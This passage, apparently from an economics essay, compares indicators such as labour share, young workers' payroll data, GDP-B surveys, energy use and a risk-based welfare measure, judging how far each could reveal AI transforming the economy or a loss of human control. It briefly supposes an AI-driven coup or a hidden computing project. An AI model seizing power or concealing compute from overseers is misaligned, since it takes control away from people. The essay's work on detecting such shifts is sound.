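In the simplest accounts, labour's and capital's shares of income add up to the whole, so measuring one gives the other. A falling labour share is a reasonable warning of gradual disempowerment, because it shows that companies depend less on people's work. It is little use as a warning of a coup, which could happen while most people still had jobs.

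Changes in hiring may appear sooner, but Chen (2026) points out in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* that when employers respond to AI by not filling new positions, the effect is hard to detect in real time because nobody loses a job.

Payroll records can help, because they show employment by age and occupation. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses records from 25,000 American firms, covering 4.6 million workers in November 2022. Since then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen 3.8 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. Employment across all ages has risen 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 percent in the least exposed. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up only 7.4 percent of that total.

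The lab also finds that young people's employment has done worse in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, but not where they mostly work alongside it. This fits the idea that AI is replacing beginners, but other research reviewed by the lab weakens that conclusion. One study attributes a similar decline in junior hiring to exposure to remote work, and a Danish study finds that the changes are unrelated to whether a firm encourages its staff to use AI. Payroll data can therefore reveal a change early without establishing that AI caused it.

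### Surveys about free goods

The GDP-B surveys by Brynjolfsson and colleagues put a money value on free products. Suppose 200 million Americans use a free AI assistant and would want an average of $20 a month to give it up. The assistant is worth $48 billion a year to them, about 0.15 percent of American GDP, even if GDP records almost none of it.

Trammell accepts that a perfect survey of this kind would solve the usual problem with new goods, which is that people would often have paid far more than a product's first price. But it would not change the results in his own examples.

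GDP-B could also misleadingly record a loss of control as a gain. A worker who can no longer do her job without an AI assistant would demand a lot of money to give up the assistant. The survey would count her answer as a large benefit, although part of it reflects dependence. Similarly, the measured benefits to a whole tax office would rise as the office became less able to work without AI.

### Energy use

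Economists can measure energy use in physical units, without choosing prices. Trammell recommends this measure to anyone who wants to know how fast people are using up the universe's resources. It could also reveal a growing population of robots whose products had become too cheap to count for much in GDP.

Fast growth in a small sector takes time to show in the total. If data centres use 5 percent of a country's electricity and their use grows 50 percent a year, they add 2.5 percentage points to growth in electricity use in the first year. Five years later they use more than a quarter of the total and add about 14 points. By then, total electricity use would be growing far faster than usual, even if GDP wasn't.

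Gains in efficiency weaken the link between energy use and computing. Nordhaus calculates that the power needed for a given rate of computing fell about ten-trillion-fold between ENIAC, a 1940s computer, and the desktop machines of his time. AI could therefore become far more capable without using much more energy. Conversely, a company may use enormous amounts of electricity to train systems that earn little. A sudden rise in electricity use at one site might reveal a secret computing project, but it would barely show in national totals.

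### A measure of welfare based on risk

In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones propose estimating welfare from what people will pay to avoid dying. If a typical person would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, 100,000 such people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life.

How much a person would pay to reduce her risk of death depends on how good she expects the rest of her life to be and on how much she would miss the money. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell sets the value of being dead at zero, so the value of a statistical life reflects everything that makes being alive better than being dead. People value an extra dollar less as they get richer, so economists have to correct for this before comparing the value of a statistical life across years.

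Interest rates provide the correction. Suppose people are 1 percent a year impatient and can earn 4 percent on their savings. They will save until an extra dollar next year is worth 3 percent less to them than an extra dollar now. This gives

growth in lifetime welfare = growth in the value of a statistical life + impatience − interest rate

If the value of a statistical life rises 6 percent a year, welfare rises 6 + 1 − 4, or 3 percent. Both the value and the interest rate are in ordinary dollars, so the method avoids the price indices that cause trouble for real GDP. It can also reflect things that GDP leaves out. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* lists political freedom, crime and climate as examples in its account of the paper.

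Trammell and Jones estimate that lifetime welfare in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while the usual calculations from consumption show that it roughly doubled. Their result is very sensitive to the interest rate, because a difference of 4 percentage points a year compounds to more than twentyfold over eighty years. They use the rate on short-term government debt, and if the right rate were 4 points higher, the same method would show that welfare had fallen by more than half. Until economists agree on the rate, the measure is better for showing how uncertain GDP is as a guide to welfare than for triggering a law.

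In principle, this measure could reflect a loss of control, because people who expected AI to make the rest of their lives worse would pay less to stay alive. But they would have to notice the danger first, and people who were content with their loss of influence would not pay less.

### Comparing the measures

Trammell concludes that no single number can replace GDP, because people ask several different questions about how fast the world is changing. The table compares how the measures bear on whether AI transforms the world before it accelerates GDP.

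| Measure | What it detects | Leads or lags output | Could it register a loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | Faster growth in goods and services, mostly paid for | Moves with output, published later | Only if the loss changes output |
| TFP growth | Output that more capital and labour don't explain | Moves with output, published later | No |
| Capital and labour shares | Income moving from workers to owners | Could lead | A gradual loss of economic power, but not a coup |
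| Supply-chain capital share | Machines making machines without workers | Could lead explosive growth, but published slowly | It could show when AI no longer needs workers, possibly too late |
| Information capital share | Investment in computers and software | Leads | No |
| Real interest rates | Expectations of fast growth or catastrophe | Lead if investors are right | Only one that investors expect |
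| Young workers' employment | Early automation of office work | Could lead | Only as an early sign of a gradual loss |
| GDP-B | Benefits of free goods | Moves with use of the goods | No, and it can count dependence as a benefit |
| Energy use | Physical growth of computing and industry | Leads while companies build data centres | Rarely, for example through a hidden computing site |
| Trammell and Jones's measure | Changes in lifetime welfare | Could lead, because it includes expectations | Only if people notice and expect worse lives |
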